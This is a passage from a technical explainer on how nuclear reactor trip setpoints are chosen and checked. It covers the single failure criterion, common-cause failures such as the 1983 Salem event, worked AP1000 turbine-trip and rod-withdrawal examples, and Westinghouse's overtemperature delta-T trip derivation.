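A plant has many control systems that correct small disturbances before a trip becomes necessary. They adjust the control rods, feedwater, pressuriser sprays and flow of steam to the condenser. Analysts generally give these systems no credit, meaning they leave any help from them out of the calculation. This is because the systems don't have to meet the same standards for redundancy, emergency power and earthquake resistance as safety systems, and a fault in one of them may have started the event.

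But analysts include a control system if it would make the event worse. For a turbine trip, for example, they assume that the pressuriser sprays work when calculating DNB and fail when calculating pressure. Under the AREVA and EDF rules, analysts can also count on helpful ordinary systems that are already running and are not interrupted by the event.

The AP1000 analyses make a few exceptions. If a main steam isolation valve fails to close after a steam pipe breaks, Westinghouse assumes that other valves, including those at the turbine, will stop the steam. In some events it also assumes that a circuit will switch off the pressuriser heaters. It lists every exception, so a reviewer can question each one.

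The rule has a larger effect in the AP1000 than in older plants because the AP1000's safety systems are passive, and its ordinary feedwater pumps, cooling pumps and diesel generators are not safety systems. Chapter 15 generally gives these active systems no credit, although operators would use them first. *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, a chapter of the NRC's review of the design, explains why they still matter. The passive systems rely on small forces from gravity and differences in density, so a valve may stick where a pump would have pushed it open, and there is little operating experience with such systems. The NRC therefore uses a risk assessment to decide which of the uncredited systems need oversight.

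### Loss of power from the grid

A large power station helps to keep its grid stable, so the grid may fail if the station's turbine stops. The plant's coolant pumps then lose their power supply. General Design Criterion 17 requires power systems that can keep the fuel and the coolant circuit within their limits, and Westinghouse cites it as the reason for analysing events with a loss of grid power. Westinghouse treats that loss as a consequence of the turbine trip, so it does not count as the single failure.

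In the AP1000, the turbine trips 5 seconds after the plant reaches a reactor trip condition, and Westinghouse assumes that the grid fails 3 seconds after that. The control rods start to move within about 2 seconds of the trip condition and take another 2.5 seconds to fall 85 percent of the way, so the pumps slow down only after the power has dropped. If the grid failed at the same moment as the trip condition, the flow would fall while the reactor was still producing much of its power, and the DNBR could be lower. Westinghouse justifies the 3-second delay by the stability of the grid, so this assumption depends on equipment outside the plant.

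Losing the pumps can make an accident milder. For a large pipe break, Westinghouse found that losing grid power immediately, which stops the pumps, was milder than leaving them on until they trip automatically, less than 10 seconds into the accident.

### The single failure criterion

The General Design Criteria require the most important safety systems to work even after a single failure, which is an occurrence that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function. If one occurrence disables several components, such as pumps that share an electrical supply, it counts as one failure. Criterion 21 sets this requirement for the protection system, Criterion 34 for decay heat removal, and Criterion 35 for emergency core cooling.

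The definition does not specify what counts as a failure or when it may happen. NRC staff described their practice in SECY-77-439, a paper to the agency's commissioners that E. G. Case signed in August 1977. Chilk (1977), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded that the commissioners had asked about the paper's progress that June, at a briefing on electrical supplies.

Westinghouse summarises the paper in the *AP1000 Design Control Document* and bases its own rules on it. In an active failure, a component does not move or run as it should. For example, a valve stays closed, a pump does not start, or a signal never arrives. In the AP1000's passive safety systems, a valve that moves without a command is also an active failure, unless the design prevents this, for instance by disconnecting the valve's power. A single wrong or missing action by an operator also counts.

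A passive failure is a structural one, such as a cracked pipe or a leaking seal in a fluid system. Westinghouse assumes no such failure in the first 24 hours, and none at all in strong pipes or in systems at low pressure and temperature. It also rules out blocked pipes. These exclusions rest on a judgement that pipes rarely fail just when they are needed.

For each event, analysts look for the one active failure that worsens the result most and include it in the calculation. For the EPR, AREVA and EDF also assume that the most important piece of equipment for the event is out of service for maintenance.

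### Four channels and two votes

Most trips still work if a sensor fails. In the AP1000, four channels measure each quantity, and two of them must pass the setpoint to cause a trip. The table shows how this arrangement handles faults.

| State of the four channels | What causes a trip |
| --- | --- |
| All work | Any two of the four |
| One is dead | Any two of the other three |
| One is dead and one is out for testing | Both of the other two |
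| One wrongly signals danger | Any one of the other three |

If a plant had only three channels, and one was out for testing when a second failed, only one would still work, and a trip needs votes from two. The fourth channel lets staff test the system while the reactor is running.

With this voting, a failed channel usually doesn't change the calculated accident, because the other channels still cause the trip at the assumed value and after the assumed delay. Westinghouse lists the failure it assumes for each event. In 18 cases, including the turbine trip and the loss of coolant flow, that failure is the loss of one protection division, one of the four separate groups of protection equipment.

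In the other 11 cases, the assumed failure is a valve:

- After a loss of feedwater, one of the valves that start the passive heat exchanger stays closed. Water then flows to the heat exchanger only through the other valve, and the exchanger removes decay heat more slowly.
- After a steam pipe breaks, a valve on one of the tanks of borated water stays closed, so less boron reaches the core.
- After a steam generator tube breaks, a relief valve on the same steam generator sticks open, and radioactive steam can escape directly to the air.

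The trip works in all three events, but shutting down the chain reaction is only part of the task. In older plants, the worst failure after a pipe break is often the loss of an emergency diesel generator, because it disables every pump that generator powers. A lower trip value does little to make up for a disabled pump, so the designers have to provide another pump or a larger one.

### Failures with a common cause

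The criterion does not cover two independent failures, however likely they are. It also does not cover an operator who makes several wrong decisions because they misunderstand the situation. Westinghouse specifically excludes such errors of thought.

Its most serious gap for a trip is common-cause failure, in which the same weakness disables components that are supposed to back each other up. Suppose that each of four channels has a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail is:

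4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is four in a million. Now suppose that one in 20 failures of any channel has a cause that disables all four. The chance of losing the trip is then at least 0.01 × 0.05, or 500 in a million. This is more than 100 times higher, and adding a fifth identical channel would hardly reduce it.

An anticipated transient without scram (ATWS) is an AOO in which a common-cause failure prevents the reactor from tripping when it should. The NRC places ATWS outside the design basis because the design basis assumes that the protection system can withstand any single failure. During an ATWS in a pressurised water reactor, the water heats up and reduces the power through the feedback described above. This feedback is weakest early in the fuel cycle, when the pressure could rise furthest.

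The NRC had debated the problem for more than a decade when it occurred at the Salem plant in New Jersey. On February 25, 1983, Unit 1 was starting up, at about 12 percent power, when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The sensors and logic worked and sent a trip signal, but neither of the two trip breakers opened, though either one would have been enough to trip the reactor. An operator tripped it by hand about 30 seconds later, and there was no damage because the power was low.

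Each breaker had a device that should have released the latch when the signal cut the voltage. Both devices stuck, and investigators blamed poor maintenance and lubrication. The manual trip succeeded because it also energised a separate coil in each breaker. The same automatic failure had happened three days earlier, but an operator had tripped the reactor at almost the same moment and nobody noticed the failure. The voting logic could not have prevented either failure, because the fault was downstream of it.

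In 1984 the NRC adopted Section 50.62, a rule on such events. It requires pressurised water reactors to have equipment that starts emergency feedwater and trips the turbine if the reactor fails to trip. This equipment must be separate from the normal trip system and different in design. Plants designed by Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox must also have a second, different system for releasing the control rods. Boiling water reactors need an alternative way to insert the rods, an automatic trip of the recirculation pumps and a system that injects boron. After Salem, the NRC also had Westinghouse plants connect the automatic trip signal to the separate coil that had worked when operators tripped the reactor by hand.

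Section 50.62 requires equipment, but the Chapter 15 analyses still assume that enough of the trip system works. The trip values from these analyses therefore do not protect against a failure of the trip system itself.

### Should reliability estimates replace the criterion?

The main argument against the criterion is that it ignores probability. If an upset happens once a year and two independent failures each have a 1 in 100 chance of following it, the full sequence occurs about once in 10,000 years. The criterion does not require anyone to analyse that sequence. It does require analysts to show that the plant can cope with a large pipe break followed by the failure of a particular valve, which might occur only once in 100 million years (a break every 100,000 years and a valve that fails once in 1,000 times). The criterion can therefore lead designers to spend money on the rarer problem.

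A probabilistic risk assessment would include both sequences and weigh them by frequency. It could also show when a third pump would reduce risk less than a second pump of a different kind.

The case for keeping the criterion is that engineers can apply it without knowing how often anything fails. A reviewer can take a diagram of the plant, remove one component at a time and see whether the system still works. A designer can't use an optimistic estimate of a valve's reliability to justify having only one valve. The criterion is especially useful for new equipment, which has no record of failures.

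Reliability estimates, like the criterion, are weakest for failures with a common cause. In the four-channel example, the result depended almost entirely on the share of such failures. They are rare, so engineers have little data on them, and a better design or maintenance programme may make the old data irrelevant. Few people would have predicted the failures at Salem, where two breakers stuck twice in three days.

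NRC staff set out several alternatives in *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005). The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety agreed that it was too early to choose one. In its letter to the NRC, the committee recommended asking the industry and others whether the benefits would justify the cost of further work. The following year, the NRC made this work part of its plan for Part 53, the voluntary licensing rules that it did not approve until 2026.

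The agency has used both methods together. For the AP1000, designers had to satisfy the single failure criterion in Chapter 15 and estimate the plant's risk without counting on its standby non-safety systems. The NRC explains that the targets were fewer than one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years and fewer than one large release in a million. If the plant needed a non-safety system to meet them, that system became subject to oversight. In 2019 the commissioners allowed an exception for NuScale's small reactor, whose accident analysis did not have to assume that a certain valve would fail to close.

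This combination seems better than either method alone. The criterion guarantees minimum redundancy even if the failure data are wrong, and the risk assessment can reveal likely combinations of failures that the criterion misses. Neither can rule out a common cause that nobody has thought of, so Section 50.62 requires backup equipment of a different design.

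## How do the calculations fix the trip value?

Analysts find a trip value mostly by trial and error. They choose a candidate, calculate the limiting events with the trip at that value, and compare the worst result with the acceptance criterion. If that result fails, they move the value closer to normal operation or change something else in the plant, then recalculate. If it passes, they can keep the value or move it further from normal operation to avoid needless trips.

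Changing one trip value can affect several events. It may let a different trip act first or make a mild event the limiting case, so analysts have to repeat every calculation that involves that trip.

### The condition a trip value must meet

A rising pressure passes the analytical limit and keeps rising until the control rods take effect. Engineers call this further rise overshoot. The trip protects the plant if:

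L + R₁ + R₂ < C

- L is the analytical limit.
- R₁ is the rise from the moment the pressure reaches L until the rods begin to fall.
- R₂ is the further rise from then until the rods take effect and the pressure peaks.
- C is the acceptance criterion, such as 110 percent of design pressure.

Suppose the pressure rises by 40 psi per second during a 2-second delay, then rises another 50 psi before it peaks. The overshoot is 80 + 50, or 130 psi. If the criterion is 2,748 psia, the limit must be below 2,618 psia. An event with twice the overshoot would need a limit below 2,488 psia, so the event with the larger overshoot sets the ceiling. The starting pressure and the other assumed conditions affect the result through R₁ and R₂.

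For a trip on a falling quantity, such as coolant pressure, analysts subtract the overshoot from the limit, and the result has to stay above the criterion.

The delay before the rods begin to fall differs from one trip to another. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives these values:

| Trip | Assumed limit | Assumed delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low pump speed | 90 percent | 0.767 seconds |
| High neutron flux | 118 percent | 0.9 seconds |
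| Low coolant flow | 87 percent | 1.45 seconds |
| High pressuriser pressure | 2,460 psia | 2.0 seconds |
| Low pressuriser pressure | 1,800 psia | 2.0 seconds |
| Overtemperature delta-T | Varies with plant conditions | 2.0 seconds |

For the flux trip, Westinghouse divides the 0.9 seconds into 0.583 seconds for the instrument channel to produce a signal, 0.167 for the breakers to open and 0.15 for the coils to release the rods. Startup tests must show that the real delays do not exceed the assumed ones, and technicians remeasure the response times periodically. The rods add little shutdown reactivity at the start of their fall, so in Westinghouse's calculation more than a second passes between the flux reaching its limit and the rods having much effect.

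Analysts can't use the inequality directly when the trip measures one quantity and the criterion concerns another. The flux trip responds to power, for example, but it has to keep the DNBR above its limit. A computer program therefore calculates power, temperature, pressure and flow from moment to moment, and the analysts use these to find the lowest DNBR. The delay matters here too, because the DNBR keeps falling until the rods take effect.

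### Events that outrun the trip

In the fastest events, the exact trip value makes almost no difference. If a control rod's housing breaks, coolant pressure can eject the rod from the core in a tenth of a second. In Westinghouse's calculation for an AP1000 at full power early in the fuel cycle, the flux reaches 118 percent after 0.03 seconds and the power peaks at 0.14 seconds. The other rods don't begin to fall until 0.93 seconds. A lower trip value could trigger the signal at most 0.03 seconds earlier.

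In this event, the Doppler effect stops the rise in power, and the trip then helps end the heating. The cladding reaches its highest temperature at 2.36 seconds, well after the power peaks.

An accidental rod withdrawal during startup is slower but follows the same pattern. The flux reaches the trip value for low power after 10.4 seconds, the power peaks at 10.6 seconds, and the rods begin to fall at 11.3 seconds. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* therefore calls the effect of setpoint errors on the time of rod release negligible. The fuel survives because it stores much of the heat from this brief burst, which keeps the heat flux at the fuel rod surface far below its normal full-power value.

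Trip values matter more in slower events, where a change of a few percent can move the trip by seconds or even minutes.

### Chosen first, checked afterwards

For many analytical limits, engineers choose a value that has worked in earlier plants and then show that it satisfies the inequality. The chosen value is not the highest one that would satisfy it.

The 118 percent limit on neutron flux is an example. In principle, the analytical limit comes first and the instrument setpoint follows from it. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, Westinghouse calculates in the opposite direction. It starts from the setpoint of 109 percent and lists the errors that could delay the trip:

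| Source of error | Percent of rated power |
| --- | --- |
| Measurement of the plant's heat output | 2.0 |
| Effect of the power distribution on the detectors | 7.8 |
| Permitted mismatch between the detectors and the measured heat output | 2.0 |
| Drift and repeatability of the instrument | 0.84 |
| Effect of temperature on the instrument | 0.48 |

The square root of the sum of the squares is 8.4 percent. Adding this to the setpoint of 109 percent gives 117.4, and Westinghouse uses 118 in the accident analysis. For the startup limit, it adds an allowance of 10 percentage points to a setpoint of 25 percent. Neither sum takes fuel damage into account, so Westinghouse checks for it afterwards in the accident calculations.

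The wording of safety reports also reflects this order. NRC staff say the AP1000 results demonstrate that the design conforms to the acceptance criteria. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* concludes that the trip setpoints are "adequate" to protect the fuel. It doesn't claim that these are the highest setpoints that would do so.

A practical advantage of using a value from an older plant is that years of operation have shown how often it causes needless trips, which an accident calculation cannot show. The disadvantage is that when the value passes the accident calculations, analysts don't learn how much further it could move before one failed. To find out, they would have to raise the value in steps until one did.

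Analysts also have to recheck an inherited value whenever something that affects it changes. Some older plants, for example, measured coolant temperature in small bypass pipes. Moving the sensors into the main pipes changed the delay of the temperature trips, so they had to recalculate events such as rod withdrawal even if the trip values stayed the same.

### Example: a turbine trip

When a turbine trips, its stop valves close in about 0.15 seconds, and the pressure in the reactor circuit begins to rise.

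In its analysis, Westinghouse leaves out most of what would normally help the plant. It assumes that the turbine trip does not directly trip the reactor, that no steam flows to the condenser, and that main feedwater stops at once. The reactor keeps running until a measured quantity reaches its trip value.

Westinghouse calculates eight cases, with the weakest and strongest temperature feedback, with and without pressuriser sprays, and with and without power from the grid. In all four cases with grid power, the high pressure trip shuts the reactor down. Revision 14 of the *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives the times, in seconds after the turbine trip:

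| Sprays | Feedback | Pressure reaches the limit | Rods begin to fall | Pressure peaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working | Weakest | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Working | Strongest | 6.6 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| Not working | Weakest | 5.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Not working | Strongest | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.4 |

The delay is 2 seconds in every case, and the pressure keeps rising for 0.4 to 1.8 seconds after the rods begin to fall.

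The criterion of 110 percent of design pressure is 2,733.5 psig, or about 2,748 psia. This is 288 psi above the assumed trip limit of 2,460 psia, so R₁ and R₂ must total less than 288 psi. Westinghouse plots the pressure as a curve and states that the peak stays below the criterion, but does not give a figure for the margin.

The following rough estimate uses the published times but is not Westinghouse's own. It covers the case with no sprays and the weakest feedback, and assumes that the pressure starts at 2,300 psia and rises with the square of time. To reach 2,460 psia after 5.9 seconds, the pressure must rise by 4.6*t*² psi, where *t* is the time in seconds. It is 2,587 psia when the rods begin to fall, so R₁ is 127 psi. The pressure is then rising by 73 psi per second. If this rate falls evenly to zero over the next 1.6 seconds, R₂ is 58 psi.

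2,460 + 127 + 58 = 2,645 psia

The margin to the criterion is about 103 psi. On the same assumptions, the trip limit could rise by only about 70 psi, to 2,530 psia, because the pressure would be climbing faster by the time it reached a higher limit.

The estimate is sensitive to the starting pressure. If the pressure started at 2,200 psia, it would have to climb more steeply to reach the limit in the same 5.9 seconds, and it would peak at about 2,760 psia, slightly above the criterion. The estimate also leaves out two opposing effects. While the pumps run, the pressure at their outlets is some tens of psi higher than in the pressuriser. The pressuriser's safety valves open at about the design pressure of 2,500 psia and release steam, which lowers the peak.

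The valves are essential to the result. Westinghouse states that the main purpose of the turbine trip analysis is to show that the pressure-relieving devices are adequate. It sizes the pressuriser valves for a complete loss of heat removal from full turbine load, assuming the steam generators' safety valves work.

The valves also restrict how high the trip limit can practically be set. If the limit were above 2,500 psia, the valves might hold the pressure just below the limit, and the reactor could keep running while coolant escaped, until another trip shut it down. Westinghouse therefore sets the trip below the pressure at which the valves open. The limit could be raised by at most about 40 psi, minus an allowance for a valve that opens early.

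The case with the highest pressure does not depend on the high pressure trip limit. In that case the sprays do not work, the feedback is weakest, and grid power fails 3 seconds after the turbine trip. The coolant pumps slow to 90 percent speed at 3.47 seconds. The low speed trip then shuts the reactor down before the high pressure trip is needed, with the rods beginning to fall at 4.24 seconds and the pressure peaking at 6.3 seconds. Raising the pressure limit slightly would not change this peak, although a large increase could make one of the cases with grid power worse.

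The same is true of the DNBR. In the cases with grid power and working sprays, the DNBR never falls below its starting value. Without grid power, it drops to 1.57 after 6.1 seconds if the feedback is weakest. The pump speed trip therefore does more than the pressure trip to protect the fuel when a turbine stops.

### Example: control rods withdraw at power

If a fault in the control system withdraws a group of rods, reactivity and power rise. The rate depends on how fast the rods move and how strongly they absorb neutrons at their position. Analysts don't know this rate in advance, so they run the calculation for a range of rates.

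Engineers measure small changes in reactivity in pcm, each a thousandth of a percent. Westinghouse's analysis covers reactivity increases from a few pcm per second to 110 pcm per second. Withdrawing the AP1000's two most effective groups of rods together, at their maximum speed of 45 inches per minute, would add reactivity more slowly than the top of that range.

The *AP1000 Design Control Document* gives times for one fast and one slow withdrawal:

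| | Fast (75 pcm per second) | Slow (3 pcm per second) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip that acts | High neutron flux | Overtemperature delta-T |
| Trip value reached | 6.6 seconds | 508.1 seconds |
| Rods begin to fall | 7.5 seconds | 510.1 seconds |
| Lowest DNBR | 7.7 seconds | 510.4 seconds |

In the fast case, the flux rises from 100 to 118 percent in 6.6 seconds, an average of 2.7 percentage points per second. If it continued at that rate during the 0.9-second delay, it would be between 120 and 121 percent when the rods began to fall. This is an estimate from the table, not a published result. The heat flux at the rod surface rises more slowly than the neutron flux because the fuel pellets take several seconds to pass on the extra heat.

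In the slow case, the rods add about 1.5 percent of reactivity before the trip, three times as much as in the fast case, but temperature feedback offsets nearly all of it. Power rises slowly enough for the heat flux and coolant temperature to rise with it, so the coolant can become dangerously hot before power reaches 118 percent. The overtemperature trip, whose value depends on coolant temperature and pressure, covers these slow withdrawals.

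The trip that acts depends on the starting power as well as the speed. For the AP1000, Westinghouse reports the following:

| Starting power | Feedback | Speed in pcm per second | What ends the rise in power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 percent | Weakest or strongest | Higher speeds | High flux trip |
| 100 percent | Weakest or strongest | Lower speeds | Overtemperature trip |
| 60 percent | Weakest | Above about 20 to 25 | High flux trip |
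| 60 percent | Weakest | Below about 20 | Overtemperature trip |
| 60 percent | Strongest | Whole range | Overtemperature trip |
| 10 percent | Weakest | Above about 20 | Trip on a rapid rise in flux |
| 10 percent | Weakest | About 3 to 20 | High pressure trip |
| 10 percent | Weakest | Below about 3 | Overtemperature trip |
| 10 percent | Strongest | 30 to 110 | High pressure trip |
| 10 percent | Strongest | Below 30 | Feedback, at about 35 percent power |

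In withdrawals from full power, the lowest DNBR occurs in the slower ones, which the overtemperature trip ends. Westinghouse says this trip becomes more effective as the withdrawal slows further, because its delay matters less. The lowest DNBR is therefore probably near the speed at which one trip takes over from the other.

At 60 percent power with the weakest feedback, the lowest DNBR falls as the rate of reactivity addition drops from 110 towards 25 pcm per second, because more of the extra heat has reached the coolant by the time the flux hits 118 percent. Between 25 and 20 pcm per second, the flux and overtemperature trips are about equally effective. Below 20, the overtemperature trip acts first and the lowest DNBR rises again.

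Below about 3 pcm per second, the lowest DNBR falls again. The withdrawal is slow enough for safety valves on the steam generators to open before the trip. The valves remove heat, which eases the event slightly but also slows the rise in coolant temperature. The overtemperature trip therefore comes later, and the DNBR falls further before it. Analysts who calculated only the fastest and slowest withdrawals could miss the low point near 20 pcm per second.

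When the accident starts from 10 percent power, the DNBR drops sharply at the speeds where the overtemperature trip takes over. Westinghouse attributes most of this drop to its simplified calculation, which omits a correction that lowers the trip value when power is unevenly distributed between the top and bottom of the core. With that correction, the trip would come much earlier. The DNBR still meets its limit without it, so Westinghouse had no need to refine the calculation.

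The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* uses a similar grid of cases. They start from 25, 60 and 100 percent power, at the beginning and end of the fuel cycle, and their speeds range from that of withdrawing a single control rod assembly to that of withdrawing the most effective group. A trip on the rate of change of neutron flux ends the fastest cases, and several slower trips cover the others.

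These results suggest that if Westinghouse raised the 118 percent limit, the flux trip would act later and the overtemperature trip would take over at somewhat higher speeds. The overtemperature trip's 2-second delay matters more at those speeds, so the DNBR near the changeover would fall. The published results give no DNBR values for limits above 118 percent, so they do not show how far the limit could be raised. The flux trip also protects against other events, any of which might set a lower maximum.

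### Pressure from the other side

The accident calculations set an upper limit on the trip value of a rising quantity. A value only just above the normal operating level would satisfy that limit, but it would shut the reactor down during ordinary disturbances.

Needless trips also affect safety, because each one is another chance for the equipment that removes decay heat to fail. AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), part of the British safety report for the EPR, includes spurious reactor trips among the frequent events that the designers have to consider.

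The trip setpoint has to stay above the levels reached in ordinary disturbances, with an allowance for instrument error. The AP1000, for example, must handle a sudden load increase of 10 percent, or a steady change of 5 percent per minute, without a trip.

Before a plant operates, engineers do a separate study to check that its control systems can keep it from reaching the trips. In this study they assume that instrument errors reduce the margin to a trip, whereas in the accident analysis they assume that the errors delay the trip. The setpoint has to be acceptable in both calculations, which is easier to achieve with a more accurate instrument.

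Other features reduce needless trips without changing the trip value:

- The AP1000 can send up to 40 percent of its normal steam flow directly to the condenser. If it suddenly loses its electrical load, it can also drop selected control rods to reduce power quickly, which lets it survive a complete loss of load from full power without a trip.
- High flux signals can stop a rod withdrawal before the flux reaches the trip value.
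- The detectors used at very low power give unstable readings for a short time after operators switch them on. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes a delay that prevents a trip during this period.

The steam bypass and the rapid power reduction make trips rarer, but they do not allow Westinghouse to raise the analytical limit, because the turbine trip analysis leaves out their effects.

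A trip value at plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox has moved in both directions. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in which a relief valve stuck open, the plants' operators lowered the high pressure trip from 2,355 to 2,300 psig and raised the opening pressure of the relief valve, so that the reactor would trip before the valve opened. The lower trip value also left less room for ordinary disturbances. Several years later, the plants' owners argued from computer analyses and five years of trip records that returning to 2,355 psig would reduce the number of trips without harming safety.

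### When no value fits

Sometimes the highest acceptable trip value is too close to the ordinary operating range, or falls inside it. Every candidate value then either causes needless trips or fails an accident calculation, so the designers have to change something other than the trip value.

One option is to restrict normal operation. At lower power, the coolant heats up more slowly after a turbine trip and the fuel starts with a higher DNBR. The EPR's designers, for example, combine a trip with an operating limit on the DNBR. Suppose the DNBR must not fall below 1.2, and the fastest event reduces it by 0.5 before the rods take effect. If operators keep the DNBR at 1.7 or more, the fuel is safe even in that event. But the plant may have to run at lower power whenever its DNBR would otherwise be less than 1.7.

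A faster instrument reduces R₁. If the pressure is rising by 80 psi per second, cutting the delay by half a second reduces the overshoot by 40 psi, so the trip limit can be about 40 psi higher. Shorter delays help most in fast events. In the slow rod withdrawal, cutting one second out of 510 would make little difference.

Designers can also base a trip on a measurement that changes earlier. When the AP1000's pumps lose power, their speed falls to 90 percent in about 0.47 seconds, which triggers a trip, and the rods begin to fall 0.767 seconds later. The low-flow trip is triggered when coolant flow falls to 87 percent, and it has a delay of 1.45 seconds. If the flow falls no faster than the pump speed, the speed trip releases the rods at least 0.7 seconds sooner, as calculated from Westinghouse's figures. Without the speed trip, the reactor would spend that time close to full power while the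 flow of water through it kept falling.

A trip on a different measured variable can also help when the reactor is operating far below a fixed trip value. At 10 percent power, the flux would have to increase almost twelvefold to reach 118 percent. In the AP1000 analysis, trips on the rate of flux increase or on coolant pressure therefore detect many rod withdrawals while the power is still well below its normal level.

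If none of these changes is enough, the designers can alter the event itself. Larger safety valves lower the pressure peak, and a lower maximum rod speed slows a withdrawal. Better feedwater control can also keep an ordinary disturbance from reaching a trip value. Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* recommends examining such control for plants that reduce reactor power quickly after losing their load. Pumps and valves that match the water supply more closely to the falling heat output could prevent high-pressure trips and trips that guard against DNB.

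The same report raises the possibility of varying a loss-of-load setpoint over the fuel cycle in Westinghouse plants. Because temperature feedback is weakest early in the cycle, a value that protects the plant then may be stricter than necessary later. Varying the setpoint could avoid some needless trips, but staff would have to update it correctly, and analysts would have to show that each value was safe for its part of the cycle.

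## How is a trip derived when no single instrument shows the danger?

A pressure trip's sensor measures the same quantity that the acceptance criterion limits. DNB is harder to guard against because no instrument in a running reactor measures the DNBR. Westinghouse therefore built the overtemperature delta-T trip, which ends slow rod withdrawals, from quantities that sensors outside the core can measure.

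In February 1975 the NRC asked Westinghouse to explain how it derived the settings of this trip and of its companion, the overpower delta-T trip. Westinghouse replied in 1977, and the NRC accepted the method in April 1986. *Design Bases for the Thermal Overpower ΔT and Thermal Overtemperature ΔT Trip* (Ellenberger, Chen and colleagues, 1986), the approved version of the reply, numbered WCAP-8746-A, sets out the derivation step by step. The method calculates each setting from the damage limit, whereas engineers often inherit a trip value and check it afterwards.

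### Four measurements

The overtemperature trip uses four quantities:

- ΔT (delta-T) is the temperature of the water leaving the reactor vessel minus the temperature of the water entering it. The pipes that carry this water are the hot leg and the cold leg.
- The average coolant temperature is halfway between those two temperatures.
- The pressure comes from sensors at the top of the pressuriser.
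- ΔI (delta-I) is the power in the top half of the core minus the power in the bottom half, as a percentage of full power. It comes from neutron detectors outside the vessel, each 10 feet long and divided into an upper and a lower section.

ΔT measures power. If the pumps push water through the core at a constant rate, doubling the power roughly doubles the rise in temperature. But if the water in the hot leg boils, extra heat makes steam instead of raising the temperature, so the power could increase while ΔT stayed the same. Westinghouse therefore requires the water in the hot leg to stay below its boiling point, even though boiling there would not itself damage the core.

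Plants with three or four coolant loops have one protection channel per loop, and two-loop plants have two per loop. Each channel continuously calculates its own setpoint and compares it with its own ΔT. The reactor trips when ΔT exceeds the setpoint in at least two channels.

### Mapping the safe region

The analysts first work out which combinations of power, temperature and pressure are safe. For this step they assume a fixed pattern of power in the core. Along each rod, the power is highest in the middle, at 1.55 times the average, and falls off evenly towards both ends. The hottest rod also produces more power in total than an average rod. At full power or above, the ratio is typically 1.55. At lower power the control rods may be further into the core, which makes the pattern less even, so the analysts use:

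ratio = 1.55 × [1 + 0.2 × (1 − P)]

Here P is the fraction of full power. At half power the ratio is 1.71.

They also assume less cooling than they expect. The total flow is about 5 percent below the best estimate, 4.5 percent of it bypasses the fuel, and the hottest assembly receives 5 percent less than an equal share of the rest. Together, these assumptions give that assembly about 86 percent of the flow it would get if the best-estimate total were divided equally among the assemblies.

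A computer program called THINC then calculates the DNBR. At a given pressure and power, the analysts raise the temperature of the water entering the core until the lowest DNBR falls to 1.30, the limit Westinghouse traditionally used. They repeat this at power levels 10 to 20 percent apart and for at least four pressures. They also limit the share of steam at the top of the hottest channel to 15 percent, because the tests behind the DNB formula do not support its use beyond that.

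The boiling limit for the hot leg needs only an energy balance:

heat content of the water entering + (core power ÷ flow) = heat content of water at its boiling point

Ellenberger and colleagues describe a typical three-loop plant in which the water enters at 542.5 °F and averages 576.2 °F at full power, so ΔT is about 67 °F. At the normal pressure of 2,250 psia, water boils at about 653 °F. The hot leg is about 34 °F above the average at full power, so its water would boil if the average reached about 619 °F. At 20 percent power, the hot leg is only about 7 °F above the average, so the average would have to reach about 646 °F before the water boiled.

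The result is a set of curves, one for each pressure. At high power the DNBR sets the limit, and at lower power boiling in the hot leg does.

The analysts don't have to cover every combination, because other equipment prevents some of them. The high and low pressure trips limit the pressure, the overpower trip limits the power, and the safety valves on the steam generators limit the temperature. When steam pressure rises far enough, these valves open and hold the steam at a nearly constant temperature. This limits the reactor water's temperature too, because the water can be hotter than the steam only by the amount needed to transfer the heat.

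By a rough calculation, opening the valves would keep the reactor water far below boiling at low power. In the typical plant, the water averages about 59 °F hotter than the steam at full power, so it would be about 12 °F hotter at 20 percent. With the valves open, the steam is at about 560 °F, so the water would average about 572 °F, compared with the 646 °F at which the hot leg would boil.

### Fitting an equation to the map

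The map uses power and inlet temperature, but the protection channel uses ΔT and average temperature, so the analysts convert each point on the curves with the same energy balance.

The setpoint must then stay inside the curves. An equation that followed every bend would give the plant the most room to operate, but the protection system of the 1970s calculated its setpoint with analogue circuits. To keep the equipment simple, Westinghouse chose an equation in which the permitted ΔT varies linearly with temperature and pressure. On a graph with ΔT as height, this equation is a tilted plane.

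Four corner points determine the fit. A and B are where the line for 118 percent power meets the core limits at the high and low pressure trips. C and D are where the safety valve line meets the same two limits. A flat surface generally can't pass through all four, so the analysts try four candidates. Two follow the slope from A to C and also pass through either B or D. The other two follow the slope from B to D and also pass through either A or C.

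The following example uses invented numbers:

| Point | Pressure | Average temperature | Highest safe ΔT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2,400 psia | 590 °F | 74 °F |
| C | 2,400 psia | 620 °F | 56 °F |
| B | 1,900 psia | 565 °F | 74 °F |
| D | 1,900 psia | 600 °F | 55 °F |

The safe ΔT falls by 0.6 °F from A to C for each degree that average temperature rises, and by about 0.54 °F from B to D. Each candidate passes through three of the corners, so its safety depends on the fourth.

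| Candidate | ΔT it permits at the remaining corner | Safe limit there | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope A to C, through B | 53.0 °F at D | 55 °F | Safe |
| Slope A to C, through D | 76.0 °F at B | 74 °F | Unsafe |
| Slope B to D, through A | 57.7 °F at C | 56 °F | Unsafe |
| Slope B to D, through C | 72.3 °F at A | 74 °F | Safe |

The real limits curve between the corners, so the analysts also test each candidate at various pressures. Ellenberger and colleagues report that two of the four candidates usually protect the whole region. Westinghouse then picks whichever of those two leaves more room for normal operation. In the invented example, at 2,250 psia and 580 °F, the first candidate permits a ΔT of 75.5 °F and the fourth permits 74.2 °F, so Westinghouse would choose the first.

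With corrections for slow sensors and uneven power, the full equation is:

ΔT setpoint = ΔT₀ × {K₁ − K₂ × [(1 + τ₁s) ÷ (1 + τ₂s)] × (T − T′) + K₃ × (P − P′) − f(ΔI)}

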